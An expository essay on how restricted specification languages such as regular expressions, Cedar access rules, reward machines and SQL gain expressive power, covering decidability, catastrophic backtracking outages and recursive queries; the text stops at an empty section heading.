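# Expressiveness creep and escape hatches in restricted specification languages

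## Restricted languages and what each added feature costs

A restricted specification language lets users state what they want, but is designed not to express every computation. Regular expressions (patterns for searching text), database queries, access rules, configuration files and some languages for specifying a learning agent's rewards all began this way. Their designers left out loops, recursion or memory so that every specification would finish running and a tool could examine it beforehand. The expressiveness of such a language is the set of behaviours, queries or rewards it can describe. Users eventually want something outside that set, and the language tends to grow to include it. This gradual growth is called expressiveness creep. Several languages have grown until they became Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation a general-purpose program can, given unlimited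 time and memory.

### What the restriction buys

The best-known argument for weak languages is *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), which advises anyone publishing on the web to use the least powerful language that does the job. It argues that the more a language can compute, the less a reader can tell about a program without running it. In its example, anyone can plot, average or index weather data that a site publishes in a plain declarative format, but if the same data is inside a Java applet, the only general way to find out what the applet means is to run it and watch.

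Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, is a recent design on the same principle. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes expressiveness as in tension with the language's other goals of speed, safety and analysability. Cedar therefore has no general loops. Most of its operators take constant time, the few looping constructs take linear time, and every access decision terminates. These restrictions let a tool translate any two rule sets into a logical formula and use a solver to decide whether they permit exactly the same requests. Encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

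One Cedar example shows how analysis with a solver can catch mistakes. In a to-do application, one rule lets every user create lists and view their own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose an editor merges the two into a single rule that excludes interns. The change looks like a simple cleanup, but the solver finds a request that was allowed before and is now refused, in which an intern asks to view his own lists. Cedar also decided requests 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, a more powerful language, though the difference reflects the implementations as well as the languages.

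Analysability is how much anyone can establish about a specification without running it. Its strictest form is decidability. A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time.

### How power gets in

When designers deliberately add a feature, such as recursion in a query language, they know when the language changed and can work out which guarantees the change removed.

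Instead of adding a feature to the language, designers may add an escape hatch, which is a call from a specification to outside code or a model. Every theorem about the small language still holds, but only if the outside code finishes and returns what its name suggests.

A language can also become more powerful without anyone deciding that it should. Features that look harmless individually can combine into a general-purpose computer, and a guarantee people relied on turns out never to have held. This kind of power can even come from a language's surroundings. Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991) notes that in its model of the language Scheme, the command that abandons a running program cannot be built from the other control operator. It can be built from that operator when the same language runs behind an interactive prompt.

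This last route is probably the worst for anyone relying on analysis, because no release note marks the date.

### The ladder of machines

Theorists classify a language by how powerful a machine is needed to run everything written in it. Four machines mark the levels relevant here. Chistikov and Majumdar (2014), in *Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs*, count emptiness, equivalence and inclusion among the fundamental questions about any model of computation. Emptiness is the question of whether a machine accepts any input or, for a specification, whether anything could satisfy it. Equivalence is whether two machines accept exactly the same inputs, which an editor wants to know after a rewrite. Inclusion is whether every input that one machine accepts is also accepted by another, which matters when a specification has to stay within a safety rule. Anyone who restricts a language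 to make sure that it finishes will also ask about termination, which is whether the machine stops.

| Machine | Example of what it can check | Emptiness | Equivalence | Inclusion | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | One coffee delivery, then one mail delivery | Decidable, fast | Decidable, fast if deterministic | Decidable | Always stops |
| One stack, deterministic | A walk to a treasure and back by the same route | Decidable, at most cubic time | Decidable, enormous known bound | Undecidable | Decidable |
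| Two counters with a zero test | Equal numbers of coffees, letters and parcels, in that order | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Turing machine | Anything a program can compute | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so every question about it can be answered by searching a finite graph. Its language is empty, for instance, if no path leads from the start to an accepting state. Checking whether two automata are equivalent takes polynomial time if they are deterministic, meaning that they never have more than one possible move. A nondeterministic automaton may have several, and it accepts an input if any sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) recounts that equivalence is PSPACE-complete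 for nondeterministic automata, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory.

The next machine adds a stack, which stores items but lets the machine read and remove only the top one. The treasure example comes from *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025). The machine pushes each move of the outward walk onto the stack, then removes them one by one, checking that each return move is the opposite of the move removed. No finite automaton can do this for mazes of every size.

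Emptiness remains decidable when a stack is added, but testing it takes longer. The standard algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that no algorithm on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can take substantially less time than the square of the stack machine's size. The proof encodes a computation of T steps in a stack machine of size roughly √T. A test substantially faster than quadratic could therefore simulate any program in less time than the program itself takes, which a classical theorem rules out. This lower bound is unconditional, whereas some earlier ones relied on hypotheses that have since been refuted.

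Whether equivalence of deterministic stack machines is decidable was an open question for decades until Sénizergues proved that it is, in work published in 1997 and 2001 that won him the Gödel Prize. The best upper bound listed in *Simple grammar bisimilarity* is TOWER, a complexity class where running time can grow like a tower of exponents whose height increases with the input. Nobody knows whether the problem requires that much time, and Henry and Sénizergues describe a working program for it in *LALBLC a program testing the equivalence of dpda's*. Allowing the stack machines to be nondeterministic makes equivalence undecidable.

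Inclusion is undecidable even for deterministic stack machines. A Turing machine's run can be written as a sequence of snapshots, with every other one reversed. One deterministic stack machine can check that each odd-numbered snapshot leads correctly to the next, by pushing the first onto its stack and popping it while reading the second. Another can check the even-numbered snapshots in the same way. A sequence that passes both checks is a halting run. For any deterministic stack machine, there is another that accepts exactly the inputs the first rejects. Asking whether the second checker rejects everything the first accepts is therefore an inclusion question, and it amounts to asking whether the Turing machine never halts.

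A practical solution is to write the safety rule as a finite automaton. A tool can then combine it with the stack machine and test the product for emptiness, which is decidable. The textbook method takes time of order N⁶ for one stack machine and one automaton, and Majumdar proved that no method can take substantially less than N⁴.

A counter holds a whole number of any size. The machine can add one, subtract one and test for zero. A single counter is a weak kind of stack, a pile of identical tokens, so it costs nothing that the stack had not cost already. Two counters cost everything. Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that a machine with two of them can imitate any Turing machine. (His version had two tapes that the machine could move but not write on, which comes to the same thing.)

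*Minsky The Theorist* (Lipton and Regan, 2016) explains how a machine with two counters can simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one on each side of the reading head, and a number can encode the contents of a stack. A few such numbers a, b and c can be combined into one, 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. For example, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0 gives 18. To raise b by one, the machine starts with 18 in the first counter and 0 in the second, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first and adds 3 to the second until the first is zero. The second then holds 54, which is 2 · 3³. To find out whether b is zero, the machine divides by 3 and checks for a remainder. Both operations need a zero test, because without it the machine could not tell when a loop was done.

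Simulating a Turing machine with two counters is extremely slow. Minsky's encoding stores the tape as a binary number k and the head's position as x, in the form 2^k · 3^(2^x), so twenty written squares can push the counter past 2 to the power of a million. Nobody would run such a machine, but a tool guaranteed to give an answer for every two-counter specification would have to give one for this machine too. A language designer will find it hard to explain why users may have one counter but not two, because the second looks like such a small addition.

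For the most expressive languages, which can express any program, Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Emptiness and equivalence are undecidable too. Given any program P, we can write a specification that ignores its input, runs P, and accepts if P stops. This specification accepts something exactly when P stops, so a test for emptiness would also tell us whether P stops. So would a test for equivalence, because we could use it to compare the specification with one that accepts nothing.

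### More power or fewer words

Some features make specifications shorter without making the language more expressive. For example, a finite automaton that gives a reward on the tenth coffee delivery needs eleven states. A counter that stops at ten lets an author specify the same behavior in one line and adds no expressiveness. Such counters can still make a specification harder to analyze. Three counters that each run to 1,000 have about a billion combinations of values, and a tool that visits states one by one has to visit them all.

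*On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (Beigel and Gasarch, 2015) collects known results on how much larger a description can get when a more restricted kind of machine has to describe the same set. A deterministic equivalent of a nondeterministic finite automaton with n states can need 2ⁿ states. A finite automaton equivalent to a deterministic stack machine, where one exists, can need doubly exponentially many. For a context-free grammar, no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the size of the equivalent finite automaton, even when the set described is finite. Such a grammar is a set of rewriting rules with the power of a nondeterministic stack machine. So a specification that could in principle be written in the weaker language may be too large to write in practice.

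More compact descriptions are not always harder to analyze, though. Chistikov and Majumdar studied deterministic stack machines whose input alphabet has a single letter. These machines accept only languages that finite automata also accept, but they can be exponentially smaller. Their equivalence is still decidable in polynomial time, because an algorithm can work on the compressed descriptions directly, without expanding them into finite automata.

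The ladder cannot distinguish between two Turing-complete languages, since both can compute every computable function. Felleisen proposed a different test, which is to remove a feature and see how much of the program has to change. In his sense, a feature adds expressive power when removing it forces a reorganisation of the whole program. The loop "repeat s until e" is only a convenience, because it can be replaced with "s; while not e do s" without changing the surrounding code. The replacement does duplicate s, however, so rewriting ten nested loops produces 1,024 copies of the innermost body.

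Assignment, the ability to change a variable's value, lets a procedure that handles transactions keep a private count of them. Without assignment, the program has to keep the count outside the procedure, and every place that calls the procedure needs code to update it.

Felleisen also found that adding a feature to a language can make its programs harder to reason about. In a language without assignment, calling a function twice and discarding the first result is the same as calling it once. With assignment, a function can rewrite itself during the first call so that the second never returns. The old rule is then unsafe for any function whose code you can't see, even one that never assigns anything, so an added feature can make reasoning harder even for people who don't use it.

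The same paper contains the best argument against restriction. Felleisen conjectured that programs in weaker languages repeat patterns to make up for the missing feature, and that these patterns make programs harder for people to read and for tools to analyze. In the transaction example, a reader has to examine the whole program to confirm that the scattered additions count transactions. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn similarly concede that clumsy workarounds for a language that is too limited add their own complexity. A restriction is worthwhile only if people can still express what they need reasonably well.

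### One reward, written two ways

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of its environment, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function computes this number. A policy is how the agent chooses actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. Training seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

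Someone has to program the reward function, but the agent can usually only query it, not read it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) proposed writing the function as a finite automaton that reads events and emits rewards. They illustrate this with an agent that fetches coffee and mail in an office laid out as a grid.

Suppose the task there is one coffee delivery, then one mail delivery, worth a point each, with at most one event per step. The machine starts in a state called "waiting for coffee". A coffee delivery pays 1 and moves it to "waiting for mail"; a mail delivery then pays 1 and moves it to "finished". Every other event pays nothing and changes nothing. In ordinary code, with both memory flags false at the start of each episode, the same reward might look like this:

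```
def reward(event, memory):
    if event == "coffee" and not memory["coffee"]:
        memory["coffee"] = True
        return 1
    if event == "mail" and memory["coffee"] and not memory["mail"]:
        memory["mail"] = True
        return 1
    return 0
```

A simple tool can prove the following about the machine, and can settle the same questions for any other machine of its kind:

- Scoring a step always finishes, because it is one lookup in a table.
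- The full reward is attainable as far as the machine is concerned, by the sequence coffee, mail.
- No episode earns more than 2, because no cycle in the graph contains a rewarded move.
- Mail delivered before coffee earns nothing.
- A colleague's five-state rewrite either pays the same on every sequence of events or differs on one that the tool can exhibit. There are at most 15 pairs of states to compare.

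All of this also holds for the code, as reading its eight lines shows. Undecidability applies to the language as a whole, so individual programs can still be checked, but no method is guaranteed to work on the next function somebody writes in free code. If the author forgets the words `and not memory["coffee"]`, for example, the agent can collect a point for every coffee until the episode ends. In the machine, the same mistake is an arrow from a state back to itself with a reward of 1. A search for rewarded cycles will always find it there, but no search is guaranteed to find it in arbitrary code. Free code can also read the clock or a file, so the same deliveries can earn different rewards on different days.

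In exchange, the code can, for example, reward mail deliveries only while coffee deliveries outnumber them, with no upper limit on either count. This requires unbounded counting, which Toro Icarte and colleagues list among the things a reward machine cannot express.

Both versions also depend on an external labelling function, the code that turns raw states of the environment into events such as "coffee". In a grid, this function compares two coordinates. In a real office, it might be a classifier applied to a camera image. If the classifier mistakes an empty cup for a full one, the machine will give the reward for the empty cup, even though every proof about the machine still holds.

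## Regular expressions: backreferences added, then refused by some engines, since 1968

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In the basic notation, two patterns side by side mean one and then the other, `|` means either of two, and `*` means any number of repetitions, including none. So `ab*` matches an a followed by any number of b's. These patterns describe exactly the sets of strings that finite automata accept, so a tool can always decide whether two patterns match the same strings. Extra notation such as `+` (one or more), `?` (optional) and `[a-z]` (any of these letters) makes patterns shorter but can't describe any new sets of strings.

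Ken Thompson, later a co-creator of Unix, brought regular expressions to programmers in his version of the text editor QED, and in 1968 he published a fast way to run them. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, explains the method with the pattern `abab|abbb` and the text abbb. After reading ab, the automaton built from the pattern could be on either branch, so Thompson's method follows both by keeping a list of every possible state. The third letter, b, eliminates the first branch, and the fourth completes the second. The method reads each letter once, and the number of states on the list is at most about the length of the pattern. Matching a pattern of length m against a text of length n therefore takes time proportional to mn at worst.

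### What a backreference adds

A backreference matches a second copy of whatever an earlier part of the pattern matched. In `(cat|dog)\1`, the parentheses capture some text and `\1` matches only the same text again, so the pattern accepts catcat and dogdog but not catdog. The backreference adds no expressive power here, because `catcat|dogdog` matches the same strings. But Kumabe and Uezato (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, give a pattern with no equivalent finite automaton. In everyday notation it is `((0|1)*)\1`, which accepts any string of 0s and 1s written twice.

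To see why, suppose an automaton with 1,000 states could recognize exactly those strings that consist of some string written twice. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, so two different ones, u and v, must leave the automaton in the same state. Whatever follows, it will then give the same result for both. It must accept u followed by u, so it also accepts v followed by u, which is not a string written twice. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

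Matching with backreferences always finishes, so they do not make the language Turing-complete, but they can make matching very slow. Aho proved in 1990 that this kind of matching is NP-complete when the pattern is part of the input. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large family of hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Universe of Discourse's *Perl Regular Expression Matching is NP-Hard* lists three such problems that people have encoded as patterns, including graph colouring.

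A version of the colouring problem asks whether three colours are enough for a map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. We can write a text with `rgb;` once for each country, followed by `rg rb gr gb br bg;` once for each border. The pattern captures one letter from each country's block. For a border between countries 1 and 2, it requires `\1\2` to appear in that border's block, which lists the six pairs of different colours. The pattern matches exactly when the map has a valid colouring.

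Matching is easier when the pattern is fixed and short, as it usually is in real programs. For a fixed pattern with k capturing groups, Kumabe and Uezato report that the best general algorithm takes time proportional to n to the power 2k + 1, which is cubic for one group. They also prove, under a standard hypothesis, that no algorithm can do substantially better than n to the power 2k for all such patterns.

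### Backtracking and its cost

Backtracking is the other common way to run a pattern. The engine follows one branch, and if that fails, it returns to the last choice and tries the next option. When matching `abab|abbb` against the string `abbb`, it tries `abab`, fails at the third letter, goes back to the start and tries `abbb`. Backtracking makes backreferences easy to implement because an engine that follows one path at a time always has a single captured text to compare against. Thompson's method, by contrast, merges all paths that reach the same state, even if they captured different text.

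The early Unix tools ed and grep backtracked too, but their patterns lacked `|` and grouping, so backtracking could cause few problems. Al Aho's egrep (1979) supported the full notation and used an automaton. Then Henry Spencer rewrote a Unix pattern library from scratch with backtracking and gave it away. According to Cox, Spencer did not know that a faster algorithm existed, and warned in the documentation that putting his code inside egrep would be a mistake. The library became the basis of the engines in Perl, Python and PCRE, the C library that PHP uses. In a second article, *Regular Expression Matching*, Cox (2009) judged Spencer's library and its descendants to be more widely used than the virtual machines of Java, Flash, .NET, Perl, Python and PHP combined.

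As a result, most programming languages came to use backtracking for every pattern, including the great majority that have no backreference. The pattern `(aa*)*`, an example from *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), shows how bad this can get. It has one repetition inside another. It can't match the whole of aaab because of the b, but a plain backtracking engine makes eight attempts before it gives up: aaa, aa·a, aa, a·aa, a·a·a, a·a, a and finally nothing at all, where the dots separate repetitions of the outer group.

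Each extra `a` doubles the number of attempts. All the old attempts recur, and an equal number of new ones reach the last `a`, because each gap between two letters may or may not be a break between groups. With n letters there are 2ⁿ attempts. In the milder pattern `a*a*`, two adjacent repetitions can divide the letters between them in (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways.

| Number of a's before the b | Attempts with `(aa*)*` | Attempts with `a*a*` | Letters read by Thompson's method |
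|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 66 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 231 | 21 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 496 | 31 |

At ten million attempts a second, the nested pattern takes under two minutes on thirty letters and about three and a half years on fifty. Programmers call this catastrophic backtracking. Neither pattern contains a backreference, and both accept exactly the same strings as `a*`, so a tool that compares patterns only by the strings they accept would find no difference between the three.

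Real engines behaved much like this. Cox tested a pattern made of n copies of `a?` followed by n copies of `a`, on a text of n a's. With n = 29, Perl took over a minute, while his implementation of Thompson's method, less than 400 lines of C, took twenty microseconds. PCRE stopped returning the right answer at n = 23 because it reached its maximum number of steps.

Felleisen observed that a new feature can hurt people who never use it. Backreferences did so by slowing down simple patterns, which now ran on an engine that could also handle the complicated ones, though the simple patterns kept their meaning and all the theorems about them still held. Cox pointed out that the slowdown was unnecessary, since an engine could use Thompson's method by default and backtrack only when it met a backreference.

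### Two outages

On 20 July 2016, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) reproduces the technical part of the company's postmortem. The cause was the pattern `^[\s\u200c]+|[\s\u200c]+$`, which trims whitespace from both ends of a line. A post contained a line with about 20,000 consecutive whitespace characters that were not at its end. The engine started at the first one, matched all 20,000, and failed because another character followed them. It then started again from the second, matched 19,999, and failed again, and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks.

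The post was on the home page, so every visit to that page triggered the search again. Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff* quotes another part of the postmortem, which explains why the whole site failed. The load balancer, which distributes visitors among servers, used the home page to test whether a server was healthy. When the page became slow, the load balancer took the servers out of service. Stack Overflow replaced the pattern with a substring function, and planned to audit its other patterns and add a way to switch off the health check.

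Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a much larger outage on 2 July 2019, which it describes in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019). At 13:42 UTC an engineer released a new firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in web pages. The rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the firewall still ran its pattern on real traffic. The critical part of the pattern was `.*.*=.*`, where a dot stands for any character. Processors handling web traffic around the world soon reached nearly 100% usage, and Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic. Engineers switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

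Graham-Cumming found that the engine took 23 steps to match x=x and 555 when there were twenty x's after the equals sign. With twenty x's and no equals sign, it took 4,067 steps to find no match. Kumabe and Uezato classify the patterns in both outages as quadratic, so a check that looked only for exponential patterns would have missed them.

The pattern was one of eleven causes that Graham-Cumming lists. A few weeks earlier, someone trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had accidentally removed a guard against excessive use. The tests checked what each rule matched but not how long it took, and rule changes went to the whole network within seconds. Afterwards Cloudflare restored the guard, inspected all 3,868 managed rules by hand, began adding performance tests, and decided to switch to either RE2 or Rust's regular expression engine, which both have guaranteed running times.

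### Engines that refuse backreferences

The original awk and egrep left out backreferences, but in 2007 Cox called this strategy "no longer practical", because users had come to rely on them and the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems included them. The blog post *Russ Cox* (Daring Fireball, 2007) complained that Cox's engine did not support "backreferences or any modern regex syntax", and that he had left the hard part as an exercise.

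In the summer of 2006, Cox built Google's Code Search, which let anyone on the internet search public source code with a regular expression. With a backtracking engine, any visitor could have tied up the servers with a single pattern. Code Search therefore used automata, and over the next three years its engine grew into RE2, which Google released as open source in 2010. RE2 rejects backreferences and guarantees that matching takes time linear in the length of the text and uses a fixed amount of stack memory. It backtracks on some small inputs, but it records every combination of state and position it has visited and never explores one twice.

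Rejecting backreferences also made patterns easier to analyse before running them. From `(hello|world)+`, RE2 can work out that every match lies alphabetically between "hello" and "worldworle", so a database sorted by name can skip rows outside that range. From `(hello|hi)world[a-z]+foo`, it can work out that a matching text must contain "foo" and either "helloworld" or "hiworld". A program with thousands of patterns can look for these fixed strings first, then run only the patterns that could still match.

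Go and Rust made the same choice for their standard engines. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that both engines don't support backreferences or lookarounds (conditions on the text before or after a position) and guarantee matching time linear in the length of the text and the size of the automaton. The automaton can still be large. Such an engine expands `e{3}` into `eee`, so `(a{100}){100}` becomes 10,000 copies of `a`.

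Other languages couldn't reject patterns that their users had already written, and added defences around the old engine instead. Bhuiyan and colleagues surveyed these in 2024:

| Language | Defence against slow patterns | What happens to a pattern with a backreference |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | Automaton for every pattern | The engine rejects it |
| JavaScript (V8) | Optional automaton engine, since 2020 | Ordinary backtracking |
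| C# (.NET) | Optional automaton-style engine, since 2022 | Backtracking, with an optional time limit |
| Ruby | Remembers failed attempts, on by default since 2022 | Backtracking, with an optional time limit |
| Java | Partial caching of attempts, since 2016 | Ordinary backtracking |
| Python | None | Ordinary backtracking |

People who moved to a restricted engine had to find other ways to do some ordinary jobs, such as finding doubled words like "the the", which the pattern `(\w+) \1` matches. Go's standard regular expression package doesn't support backreferences, but a programmer can capture two neighbouring words with a pattern and use ordinary code as an escape hatch to compare them. When the captured text has only a few possible values, the programmer can list every repetition, replacing `(cat|dog)\1` with `catcat|dogdog`. For three arbitrary lower-case letters, the list would have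 17,576 entries.

An escape hatch can also limit how an engine can work. Java lets a program insert its own code into the matching process, and Cox concluded that this interface requires a backtracking engine.

Users who kept backreferences have had to repair slow patterns by hand. Kumabe and Uezato describe two published vulnerabilities that came from essentially the same pattern, which took cubic time to match. One patch reduced this to quadratic time, while the other made linear-time matching possible but changed which strings the pattern accepts. Without the backreference, a tool could have compared the old and new patterns and produced a string that only one of them accepts.

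### How often people need the feature, and how often patterns are slow

Backreferences are rare in the rules of Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks. In *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found them in 278 of the 11,385 distinct patterns, or 2.4%, in Snort's registered ruleset as of November 2025. The remaining patterns do not require an engine that supports backreferences, although security rules may well differ from patterns in other software.

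Liu and colleagues also found 45 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Snort rules, all involving backreferences and taking quadratic time or worse. Earlier detectors could miss such cases because they relied on a theory in which each step takes constant time, whereas a backreference can compare thousands of characters in one step. For example, the older detectors would classify `(a*)\1b` as safe. On a text of n a's with no b, if the group captures k letters, the engine compares k more letters and then fails to find a b. It tries this for every k up to n/2, which adds up to about n²/8 comparisons, or 50 million for 20,000 letters.

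Slow patterns seem to be common on the web. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study by Staicu and colleagues that found 339 of 2,846 popular websites (about 12%) vulnerable to regular expression denial of service (ReDoS). They also cite Davis and colleagues, who ran patterns in eight programming languages and found that 25% of the patterns differed in meaning or speed between languages. A pattern that is safe in one language may therefore be unsafe when a programmer copies it into another. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) collects 490 published ReDoS vulnerabilities and tests five detection tools, which often disagree about which patterns are vulnerable.

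It is less clear how much harm slow patterns do. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 research papers and found that only 7 considered whether an attacker could reach the slow pattern in a complete application. In one influential study, a ten-second delay required inputs of 100,000 to a million characters, but two common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. The reviewers knew of no public description of a real attack that exploited a slow pattern, and some developers dismiss the warnings as noise. However, they also found that delays of under a second could be enough to disrupt a server. The outages at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare were accidents, and the risk of such accidents is enough reason for a site that processes text from strangers to want a guarantee against slow matching.

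The newer defences help. Bhuiyan and colleagues ran 500 patterns that a detector had flagged as exponential and 500 flagged as polynomial on engine versions from before and after the defences were added, switching on any that were optional. Exponential behaviour disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java. Some polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java.

### Linear-time engines win features back

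*Derivative Based Nonbacktracking Real-World Regex Matching with Backtracking Semantics* (Moseley, Nishio and colleagues, 2023) describes the optional .NET engine. After reading each letter, the engine replaces the pattern with its derivative, a pattern for the text that must still follow. Reading `a` turns `abb|ac` into `bb|c`, and then reading `b` leaves `b`. The text matches if the final pattern accepts the empty string.

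Derivatives make it easy to add "and" and "not". To find the derivative of "P and Q", the engine takes the derivatives of P and Q separately and joins them with "and". *RE#* (2024) describes an engine that supports both operators, as well as lookarounds, without backtracking. With "and", a user can search for a paragraph that contains five given words in any order by joining five short patterns, whereas the obvious way in ordinary notation is to list all 120 orders. *Derivative Based Extended Regular Expression Matching Supporting Intersection, Complement and Lookarounds* (2023) reports that none of the leading non-backtracking engines then supported "and", "not" or lookarounds. "And" and "not" don't let users describe any new sets of strings, so an engine that adds them can still use finite automata, though the automata may become much larger.

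Basic lookarounds also stay within that limit. The lookahead `(?=b)` checks that a `b` comes next without moving past it. An engine can run the condition over the text once, mark every position where it holds, and consult the marks during the main search. Some earlier designs started a new search at each lookaround, which could take polynomial time when the lookaround was inside a repetition. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2023) gives an algorithm whose time is linear in both the pattern and the text, but whose memory use grows with the product of the two. *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025) contains the first formal proof that the main algorithm behind RE2, Go, Rust and V8's optional linear engine returns the results the JavaScript standard specifies.

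Backreferences are much harder to add back while keeping matching fast. *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Nogami and Terauchi, 2025) gives a quadratic-time algorithm for patterns with one captured group and one reference to it, a form common in practice. Kumabe and Uezato reduced this to n log² n, which they would count as close enough to linear to be safe. However, their running time also has a factor that grows exponentially with a power of the pattern's length, and they describe the algorithm as quite complex. They also proved that some patterns with just two groups, each referenced once, cannot be matched in near-linear time unless triangles in a network can also be found that fast, which researchers doubt.

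The newest algorithm covers more patterns but takes quadratic time. *Regular Expression Matching with Ordered Linear Backreferences* (Bille, Gørtz and Jessen, 2026) allows several groups, as long as all references to one group come before the next group is captured and all of them are outside `*` and `|`. With k references, the algorithm takes time proportional to n²m + n²k log n. For a text of 20,000 characters, n² alone is 400 million, twice the number of checks that caused the Stack Overflow outage.

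## SQL: from relational algebra to recursion and procedural code, since 1970

Database queries also began in a language in which every program finishes. In 1970 Edgar Codd, at IBM, proposed storing data in relations, tables whose rows have no order and no duplicates. He then defined relational algebra, a small set of operations that turn tables into new tables. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection keeps some of the columns, and a join pairs rows from two tables that agree on some value. Union merges two tables, and difference removes from one table every row that also appears in another. SQL, now the standard query language, grew out of this work.

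A query in relational algebra is a fixed expression, and each operation works through finite tables once, so every query ends. Grust's *Advanced SQL* puts the time and space for a SQL query without recursion at no more than the order of rᶜ, for a table of r rows and c columns. Adding rows does not change c, so this bound is polynomial in r. Such a query therefore cannot list every subset of a table's rows, because there are 2ʳ of them.

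The restriction also lets the database choose how to run a query. Suppose someone asks for the names of all products that one customer has ordered. The database could join a million orders with the product list and then pick out that customer's rows, or it could pick out the customer's dozen orders first and join only those. Both give the same answer, so the optimiser, the component that plans each query, can choose the one that takes less work.

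Relational algebra queries always terminate, but they cannot be fully analysed. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every query, whether some database would make it return a row. Whether two queries are equivalent is also undecidable. Both problems are decidable for queries that use only joins, projections and selections by equality, which cover a lot of everyday use.

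### What relational algebra cannot express

A manufacturer might keep a table called `parts` with one row for each direct component. A bicycle contains a wheel, a wheel contains a hub, and a hub contains a bearing. To find out whether a bicycle contains a bearing, we can join `parts` with itself to get components two levels down, then join again to get those three levels down. But a query has a fixed number of joins, and another product may have more levels. The same problem comes up in listing everyone who reports to a manager, directly or through others. Both are questions of reachability, meaning whether a chain of links leads from one item to another.

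In 1979, Al Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no relational algebra query computes reachability for every table. *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases* (1980) discussed ways to remove this limitation, such as adding reachability as an operation or adding iteration.

Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* gives a simple reason for the limit. Whether a pair of items belongs in a query's answer depends only on the links within some fixed distance of the two items. Suppose a very long chain of parts includes a part a that contains a part b, with the two far from each other and from both ends. The links around a look just like the links around b, so the query must return both (a, b) and (b, a) or neither, although only (a, b) is correct.

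Aho and Ullman's theorem did not settle whether SQL without recursion can express reachability, as Libkin points out, because SQL can also count, add and group rows. For example, it can check whether one table has more rows than another, which relational algebra cannot do. In the 1990s, researchers proved that SQL without recursion cannot express reachability, whatever arithmetic it has, provided that it can compare values other than numbers only for equality. If it can also compare names alphabetically, proving the same limit would mean solving deep problems in complexity theory.

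### Recursion enters the standard

Users who needed reachability could run a loop in their own application, sending one query per level. Oracle's database had its own extension, CONNECT BY, for following links through a hierarchy. Researchers meanwhile studied Datalog, a query language made of logical rules, in which two lines are enough for the parts list:

```
inside(x, y) :- parts(x, y).
inside(x, z) :- inside(x, y), parts(y, z).
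```

The first line means that x contains y if the table lists y as a component of x. The second means that x contains z if x contains some y that has z as a direct component.

The SQL standard had no recursion until 1999, when it gained a similar construct called WITH RECURSIVE. Databases took years to follow. According to Herlihy, Ailamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries*, SQL Server supported it in 2005, Oracle and PostgreSQL in 2009, SQLite in 2014 and MySQL in 2017. The parts query looks like this:

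```
WITH RECURSIVE inside(whole, part) AS (
    SELECT whole, part FROM parts
  UNION
    SELECT inside.whole, parts.part
    FROM inside JOIN parts ON inside.part = parts.whole
)
SELECT * FROM inside;
```

The database runs the part above UNION once, then repeats the part below it, each time extending only the rows that the previous round added.

| Round | Rows added to `inside` |
|---|---|
| Start | bicycle–wheel, wheel–hub, hub–bearing |
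| 1 | bicycle–hub, wheel–bearing |
| 2 | bicycle–bearing |
| 3 | None, so the query stops |

In round 1, for example, bicycle–wheel joins with wheel–hub to produce bicycle–hub, while hub–bearing produces nothing because the table lists no components of a bearing. The query returns six rows, and it would also work for a product with fifty levels.

### Monotone and linear recursion

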